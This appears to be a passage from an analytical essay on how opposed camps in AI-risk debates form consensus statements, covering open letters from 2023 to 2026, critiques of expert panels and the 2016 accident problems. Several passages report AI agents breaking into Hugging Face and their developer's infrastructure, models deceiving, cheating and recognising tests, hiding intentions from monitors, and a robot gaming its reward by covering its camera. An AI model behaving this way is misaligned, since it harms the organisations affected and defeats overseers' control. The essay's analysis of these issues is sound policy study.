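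The more damaging objection is that a joint letter's stated reasons have effects apart from its demands. The letter attracts press coverage, and its framing presents one danger to the public as the most important. If one side believes that the other's framing distracts governments from people already being harmed, it has a reason not to sign even when every demand in the letter is good. Researchers raised this objection within a week of the first large letter's publication.

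### The 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The best-known signatories were people worried about catastrophe, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed, as did Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models are as able as their makers claim.

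The organisers had tried to include present harms. They mentioned propaganda and job losses, and asked for audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. Their first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days in a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

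Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed with some of the Future of Life Institute letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI development. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to the software. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products. They also wanted a say for people AI already harms, such as migrants at borders with automated surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. She also thought it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant.

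The two sides were closer on policy than on anything else. The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was overstated, since watermarks and liability would help with some of them. But the letter didn't mention exploited workers or the data that companies take without permission. The two sides could probably have agreed on a short joint text about disclosure, liability and watermarks, but not on one that opened with digital minds, because the critics thought that opening was itself harmful. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Arvind Narayanan similarly complained that the letter presented a speculative version of each danger and ignored the version already hurting people.

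Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*.

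The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk was a single sentence that proposed no policy. Its brevity gave signatories less to object to but more room to interpret it differently, and some disagreed even about the danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had meant that AI was a serious risk of the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war.

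### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025, Maria Ressa, later co-chair of the UN panel, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. The organisers listed engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so people from either community could find their own concern there. The call eventually had more than 300 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba (*Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, 2025), as well as leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy (campaign press release, 2025). No prominent rejection like the one in 2023 seems to have followed.

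The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes one organiser, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as telling reporters that if nations could not agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". The signatories suggested examples, including bans on the design of biological weapons, mass surveillance and AI systems that impersonate people, but Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* notes that they did not specify which lines to set. This is the kind of agreement on an abstract principle that Sunstein describes. A government that wants to ban AI help with biological weapons but keep its surveillance cameras could still support the call.

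A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that instead named one thing to prohibit. Signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. The full wording is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

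That coalition is very wide politically, but the people the institute highlights do not include a researcher known for work on discrimination or labour. Their absence proves nothing about any individual, but those who consider superintelligence a marketing story have a reason not to sign, because a ban implies that somebody could build it. The condition for lifting the ban also depends on an undefined procedure. If the ban were law, much would depend on who counted as a scientist and how large a majority made a consensus.

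### "Pacing the Frontier" and other texts of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

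SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that every signatory worked at a company building frontier models. The letter is therefore better evidence about the companies, and no evidence about whether outside critics would have agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI were conspicuously missing.

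The signatories supported the same request but disagreed in public about slowing or stopping AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The signatories could work on the same tools for years and then disagree as soon as someone proposed using them.

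Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, criticised the wording as too soft. He suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI systems that break into other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but approved of it, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less important signatories. The ambiguity is less harmful here than in the call for red lines because it concerns the reasons for the request. The request itself is fairly clear, which is what Sunstein's kind of agreement requires.

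The employees also said they needed a government because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, though all would do better by cooperating. Agreement on pace did not extend to other subjects. Willison notes that, in the same month, Anthropic was not among the technology companies and figures behind a letter supporting open-weight models.

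| Statement | What the signatories asked for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4's level | What counts as more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction | What to do about it |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Which lines |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban with conditions for lifting it | Who decides when the conditions are met |
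| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for controlling the pace of development | Whether and when to use them |

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Bannon, progressives, trade unions and faith groups announced 34 principles in March 2026, under themes such as corporate accountability and avoiding concentration of power. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts jobs, childhood and civil liberties at the centre. Unions, which were missing from the safety report's list of civil society reviewers, helped to issue the declaration. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a call to prepare for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

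One of the latest joint texts is a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety. They urged the leading companies to work together on pacing development until they make progress on alignment and safety. The lawmakers warned of models "going rogue", so their letter extends the catastrophic-risk community's coalition into state politics. It does little to connect that community with people who work on discrimination.

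### The common-ground text

A smaller group provided the clearest test of agreement between opponents. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. That month, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which sets out their case that change will be gradual. That summer, several of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of eleven points on which they agreed. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

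Most of the points about policy are specific enough to argue with:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that would work anyway.
- Current systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Developers should have to be transparent about safety measures, independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
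- Governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the "AI 2027" group also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They printed their remaining differences beside the agreed points. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage much of the risk even if alignment research falls short. The "AI 2027" group agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail once AI becomes superhuman. Both sides support the ban on autonomous control for now, but the "AI 2027" group thinks people might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe.

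The deepest disagreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also believe that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because it would need slow feedback from the real world. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's case for the "AI 2027" side, calls this disagreement "paradigmatic", since the project's members expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

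Some of the agreement on forecasts is weak. Everyone accepted only that AI *might* still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the "AI 2027" group did so "only barely". Everyone also expected AI to function mostly as a tool, unable to operate on its own for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. That forecast has already held up badly, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months later.

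The agreement on policy has lasted better, because it depends less on dates. Transparency helps whether AI is improving itself in secret or companies are merely exaggerating what their products can do. But the list includes no measures that would slow development, such as a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a limit on computing power, although these would matter greatly if the "AI 2027" scenario came true. The agreed measures look worthwhile even to people who expect slow progress.

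The authors also disagreed mainly about the pace of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their project as a move away from writing about the present-day and near-term effects of AI. The joint statement shows that people who disagree about pace can agree on audits. But its eleven points do not include discrimination, surveillance or labour conditions, so Gebru and Bender might still object to what the auditors would look for.

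### Two audits with one name

Suppose a civil rights group and a biosecurity group both sign a demand that "independent auditors should test advanced AI systems". The civil rights group wants to stop discrimination in hiring, while the biosecurity group wants to stop people from using AI to make weapons. Both support testing, but they would disagree about what the test should cover if an official asked them to write it.

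| Question | Discrimination | Weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What do auditors test? | A hiring product, as an employer uses it | The underlying model, with its safeguards switched off |
| When? | Repeatedly, after deployment | Before release |
| How? | Compare how often equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist | Compare how well novices do laboratory tasks with and without the model |
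| Who reads the results? | Everyone, including rejected applicants | A few officials, since the details could help an attacker |
| What follows a failure? | Correction of the product, and compensation | A delay, or no release |

The tests also need different resources. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists:

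$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

If a product shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, auditors need about 900 applications from each group to detect the difference, and software can generate those in an afternoon. Detecting that a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25% takes only about 97 people in each group, but each of them has to spend weeks in a supervised laboratory.

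Suppose the laboratory study costs €2 million and each hiring test costs €50,000. The model runs inside 30 hiring products, so testing everything would cost €3.5 million, but the auditor has only €2.5 million. One option is to test only ten products, and another is to halve the laboratory study, which would then miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Each group would choose the option that protects its own test, and the sentence they signed doesn't help the official decide between the two options.

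Finding more money raises the question of who should provide it. Both groups oppose having developers pay auditors directly, because that gives auditors a reason to please developers. Employers could pay for the hiring tests, but small firms would object. A levy on developers' revenue might satisfy both groups, but they would then have to agree on how to divide it. They would also have to agree on pass marks. For hiring, the civil rights group can start from a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often suggests discrimination. The product above fails because its ratio is three-quarters. There is no comparably established figure for how much help to a novice weapon-maker is too much.

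Much of the agreement holds up under these questions. Both groups need auditors to have access to the systems, legal protection for independent testers, records of how companies use the models, and a rule against developers choosing their own auditors. Either group would want these measures if it set policy alone, so this part of the agreement is an overlapping consensus. Stix and Maas would also recommend putting it in the statement, because an official could act on it.

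The division of the money is a compromise that will last only as long as both groups need each other. If a security ministry decides to run the weapons tests itself, the biosecurity group loses its main reason to defend the shared fund. A civil rights group that foresaw this would ask for a fixed share of the money before signing.

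## Objections from those who think the risks overstated and from those who think them understated

The common-ground text shows that people with opposed views of AI can agree on a list of measures, but not that either side is happy with what the expert panels publish. Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun think that warnings of catastrophe from AI are exaggerated, while researchers at MIRI and campaigners at ControlAI think that even the most alarming consensus statements greatly understate the danger. Both sides' objections to the panels follow mostly from their beliefs about AI itself.

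### The "normal technology" thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

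The thesis depends on how long a new method takes to come into widespread use. Companies have to build products with it, people have to change their habits, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners saw little gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned from records of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

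Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, and that people will have time to catch many failures along the way. LeCun instead thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he compared the urgency about controlling superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about the safety of long-haul jets, before anyone had invented the turbojet. A breakthrough in AI methods could prove LeCun wrong without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

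Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation won't reveal whether a war will happen.

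Some who think the risks overstated doubt the usual stories of catastrophe because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before letting it make any important decision.

The AI Futures Project disputes six theses of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control AI without aligning it, and that speculative risks should be set aside. The asteroid 2024 YR4 gives the project's side some support, since astronomers kept measuring it because they didn't know whether it would hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, but they object to restrictions because they think a liberal state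 should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

### The sceptics' case against the panels

The case has three premises, and Bengio's team has a different answer to each.

One objection is that panels draw on people who were already worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the AI safety camp was well established by the time its critics came together in 2024, largely during the debate over a California safety bill. The UK government had commissioned the International AI Safety Report the year before, when worried researchers were easier to find than critics. Emily Bender makes a related complaint about how the news "constructs" expertise in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). According to the article, journalists too readily believe people in the industry, whether they promote AI or fear it, while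 ignoring AI's critics or confining them to a "sceptics box".

Bengio's team can deny this premise by pointing to its contributors, who include Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The Singapore organisers have a weaker answer because they can point to few prominent sceptics, though the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI did list Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for auditing algorithms for bias, as a participant.

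**Speculative scenarios gain credibility from appearing beside documented harms.** In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues give loss of control about eight pages, more than any of the other seven risks. They give five to AI-generated content and criminal activity, where they say the harms are well documented. Readers could easily take a chapter's length as a measure of the risk.

Sceptics charge that the report blurs documented and uncertain risks. In their executive summary, however, Bengio and colleagues write that some risks already cause documented harm while others are more uncertain but could be severe. The page count is also weak evidence of bias, because contested subjects take longer to explain. In his February interview with Transformer, Bengio went further and disputed that the scenarios are still speculative, saying that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical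 until this year". But his evidence was early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising tests. Those are elements of loss of control, and a sceptic can accept all of them and still doubt that they would lead to a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. Bengio partly agrees. He told Transformer that the use of AI to preserve monopolies or help politicians tighten their hold on power gets too little attention, though his own report contains little about it.

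One objection is that the panels give too little weight to benefits and to the limits on deployment. The 2026 safety report mentions benefits only briefly in its summary. Bengio and colleagues agree that it does, but say this is not a fault because governments asked them to assess risks. They add that people will get the full benefit of AI only if the risks are managed, since accidents and misuse destroy trust.

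Bengio and colleagues' treatment of deployment is more open to criticism. They state that people have adopted AI faster than earlier technologies such as the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had disputed this comparison ten months earlier. They cited a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A personal computer also cost far more than a free chatbot, so buying one showed more commitment. They argue that, measured by use, AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer did.

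Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about slow adoption therefore supports a calmer chapter on jobs but has little bearing on cyberattacks.

### What it means that Narayanan and Kapoor took part

According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (2025), Kapoor had some influence on the first full edition. He led a section on open models and argued that people should judge them by *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help malicious people create a biological weapon, but Kapoor said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

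His role is good evidence that Bengio's team lets sceptics write and that a sceptic can get an argument into the text, but poor evidence that sceptics accept the result. The sentence about personal computers appeared in an edition that Kapoor helped to write and Narayanan advised on, although both had argued against the comparison. They may have objected and been overruled, or may never have worked on that page.

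Kapoor also praised the 2025 report, saying it showed a global consensus on AI safety risks among people with "wildly different opinions" and that it was helpful even to set out where they disagreed. Two or three months later, he and Narayanan wrote that a consensus among experts about AI risks was unlikely. Both statements can be true if the experts agree on which risks deserve study but not on how likely they are. A minister who hears only that a well-known sceptic contributed to the report would probably overestimate how much the experts agree.

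### The pessimists' case against the panels

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the reason and the ability to remove people from its path, and developers would get no second attempt.

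MIRI announced in early 2024 that it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and would work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years. People who hold these views have reasons to distrust a consensus text.

**Agreement settles on the mildest claim that everyone shares.** Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. An agreed text has a similar problem. Suppose five drafters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Each will accept the sentence "the chance is at least *x*" only if *x* is no higher than their own estimate *p*<sub>i</sub>, so the strongest version that all five accept is

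$$x = \min_i p_i = 1\%.$$

This shows that agreement can hide alarm, but it can also hide the view that the risk is low. The lowest upper limit all five accept is 80%, so a full statement of what they agree on would give a range from 1% to 80%, which is hardly mild. The statement becomes mild only if the drafters print the lower end alone or choose a vague word like "may".

The organisers and writers of consensus statements can cite their own texts to dispute the claim that seeking consensus removes strong claims. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, so drafters can keep a strong claim by attributing it to some of the group, even without saying how many. The Singapore writers also strengthened some of their wording in 2026.

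**Research priorities assume that there is time and that developers will cooperate.** The Singapore Conference on AI wrote in 2025 that faster investment in research was needed to keep pace with "commercially driven growth in system capabilities". It took the speed of that growth as given. If researchers need 15 years to solve alignment and companies build superintelligence in five, a better list of research topics will not help much. Even when researchers find a safeguard, companies have to choose to use it.

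The organisers do not deny that time may be short. They can reply that their agenda leaves out policy and that they never claimed research would be enough. Bengio, speaking as a researcher, told Transformer that he did not know whether anyone would solve alignment before AI became transformative, but that he was putting all his energy into doing the research fast enough.

A better reply is that a halt would need research too. Governments would have to define what they were banning and check that other countries were complying. The Singapore agenda includes work on risk thresholds and on verification built into hardware, which would be as useful to ControlAI's plan as to any other. MIRI's halt would also end only once people understood AI much better, which would itself take research. The pessimists' premise is stronger against items such as better methods for training reliable systems, which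 help only if developers have time to use them.

**A list of measures suggests that the measures are enough.** Bengio and colleagues and the Singapore organisers both recommend, or at least describe, several layers of safeguards. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all four fail together with probability

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001,$$

or once in 10,000 cases. But if a system can tell when people are testing it and can also hide its intentions from monitors, one ability defeats several safeguards at once, and the chance that they all fail could be close to one in ten. MIRI's view is roughly that a superintelligence would be that kind of common cause for every layer.

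Both groups of writers deny suggesting that the measures suffice. Bengio and colleagues call current risk management insufficient, and the Singapore organisers concede that technical solutions are insufficient too. Despite these disclaimers, a minister who has just adopted seven of ten measures may still feel that the job is mostly done.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply some of the best evidence for a version of this worry. They write in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology, October 2026) that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics since 2009, and that governments never implemented most of the recommendations. A 2019 report had estimated that adequate preparation would cost only one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. In their May essay, they note that people on both sides of the AI debate support transparency,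 audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the US federal government had taken no concrete action on them. In this version, the problem would be that nobody carried out the recommendations, even if they were sufficient.

### Who went to Singapore

Pessimists also took part in the agenda. The 2025 participant list includes Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, and Mathias Kirk Bonde of ControlAI, which also sent someone in 2026. Everyone attended as an individual, so Bourgon's participation does not commit MIRI to the text. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is on the 2025 list. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", informally reviewed the 2026 safety report.

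Bourgon's presence does not show that MIRI thinks the agenda adequate, just as Kapoor's does not show that sceptics share the report's concerns about loss of control. Bourgon can believe that alignment research will probably fail and still prefer a good research agenda to a bad one. He can also want the people who write such agendas to hear the case for a halt.

### What the events of 2026 changed

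Each side found support in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models also broke into parts of its own research infrastructure. It describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, but adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that OpenAI saw warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as "civilizations" that felt frustration and sacrificed themselves, which she says distracts from the people responsible. Marcus (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agrees that the agents did "unexpectedly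 bad things" and that companies need much better ways to isolate them. These critics are right that the agents' messages don't prove they had feelings, but a company whose servers the agents broke into has the same problem either way.

The attack was awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had expected reckless systems to fail early tests and get no further. These agents misbehaved during a test and harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They admitted paying too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, being too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimating how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

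They also defend the rest of the thesis. The rogue agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if progress is gradual. The defenders argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that extra money would do more for control than for alignment. But they concede that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will take investment. This is a significant change from their original claim that no breakthroughs were needed, though they could reply that investment is not a breakthrough.

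Agents built on language models carried out a complicated attack, so such models can do real damage without human-level intelligence. But the attack is not evidence against LeCun's claim that they will never reach that level.

On the other side, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours treats the incidents as warnings. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) argues that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within the next one to ten years. The attack supports the pessimists' claim that developers do not reliably control what they build. It gives much less support to their claim that everyone will die, because Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about far more capable systems and expect the lessons from weak systems to fail on strong ones. An attack that people noticed and stopped is compatible with their view, but so is almost any incident short of a catastrophe.

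The political reaction counts slightly against one of their worries, that milder expert texts would stop people from making stronger demands. Within weeks, employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of development, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to "ban superintelligence".

Later events could give better evidence for one view or the other. If companies tighten their controls and serious incidents become rarer while agents grow more capable, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the companies' response an open question and a test of their framework. If agents learn to hide their actions faster than companies learn to detect them, the pessimists would have the better case.

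### Criticism from both sides does not show balance

A report is not necessarily about right just because one critic calls it alarmist and another calls it complacent.

Criticism from both ends is what nearly any report would get. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe near zero and Yudkowsky puts it near 100%. A panel that implied 2% would annoy both, and so would one that implied 60%. In terms of probability, the evidence changes the odds that a report is balanced by the ratio

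$$\frac{P(\text{both sides object} \mid \text{balanced})}{P(\text{both sides object} \mid \text{slanted})}.$$

Suppose both sides would object to 95% of balanced reports and 90% of slanted ones. If someone thought a report was as likely to be balanced as slanted, learning that both sides objected to it should raise their estimate that it is balanced from 50% to about 51%.

A balanced report can also be inaccurate. A panel that took a position halfway between people who thought the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth and people who thought it would miss would have been far from the truth either way. Similarly, a moderate report greatly understates the risks if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence and greatly overstates them if LeCun is right. A compromise policy isn't necessarily safe either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that open models could help society withstand the harms of normal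 AI but could also lead to loss of control over a superintelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a "middle ground" between their view and "AI 2027" is hard to find.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes three broad views of AI's future. One of them, the "mirage" view, holds that AI is overhyped and that the dangers are fraud, wasted investment and the use of systems before they are ready. With this view included, Narayanan and Kapoor are no longer at the sceptical end. Others reject their "normal technology" label altogether, as the writer Audrey Watters did in a November talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). If Bengio's team judged its balance against a range running from the mirage view to MIRI, it would find a different middle.

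The two sets of critics mostly complain about different things, so their objections don't cancel out. Sceptics object to the choice of experts and the prominence of loss of control, while pessimists object to the silence about a halt. Both could be right about the 2026 safety report, which could give loss of control too many pages and still leave out a halt, the policy that would matter most if control were lost. The report can also err in both directions. Its claim that misbehaving models usually fail or get caught was too reassuring, as events in the summer showed. Its claim that AI has spread faster than the personal computer made the technology look more disruptive than it was, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

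## What became of the research priorities of 2015 and 2016

LeCun and Yudkowsky, who hold nearly opposite views of AI risk, both signed a January 2015 open letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. A list of research topics accompanied the letter. In June 2016, six researchers published another list, on preventing accidents in machine learning. Both lists are old enough to compare with what happened next, but the Singapore agendas are still too recent.

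### Who wrote the lists and who signed

The priorities came out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute held for AI researchers and specialists in law, economics and risk. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the meeting (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn also co-founded, announced the open letter on 11 January with over 70 signatures (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The number has since grown to 11,251 (Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Bengio, Hinton, Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and five people from MIRI signed.

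The letter makes modest claims. It states that AI research is progressing steadily, that its effects on society will probably grow, and that researchers should do more to ensure that systems do what people want. People could sign it without agreeing that AI was dangerous.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* printed in late 2015, sets out the topics. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, were among those who gave feedback. The article calls the topics examples, and nobody voted on them, though attendees did vote at Asilomar two years later. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support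 for any single topic.

The 2016 list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), was the work of six researchers, not a consensus statement. Three of them were at Google Brain and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper became influential because other researchers kept citing it. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano.

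Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had a different aim in mind. They thought people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
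- *Scalable oversight.* A full inspection of every room costs too much, so the robot learns from cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- *Safe exploration.* While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* Having learned to clean factories, it uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

### A rule for scoring them

It is easy to be generous to a famous paper, so the rule should come before the verdicts. It has three parts:

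- *Appeared in use.* The problem has occurred in systems that people use for real work. If researchers have only produced it in tests, the answer is "partly".
- *Research followed.* Researchers developed methods or tests aimed at the problem.
- *Solved.* Developers have a method that reliably prevents the problem in the systems they now release.

The table marks a priority "open" unless evidence from 2025 or 2026 supports another verdict, because newer systems may no longer have the faults of older ones. The 2015 article groups its computer science topics under the same four headings for the short and the long term, so the table scores each heading once.

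| List | Problem or heading | Appeared in use | Research followed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Side effects | Yes | Yes | No |
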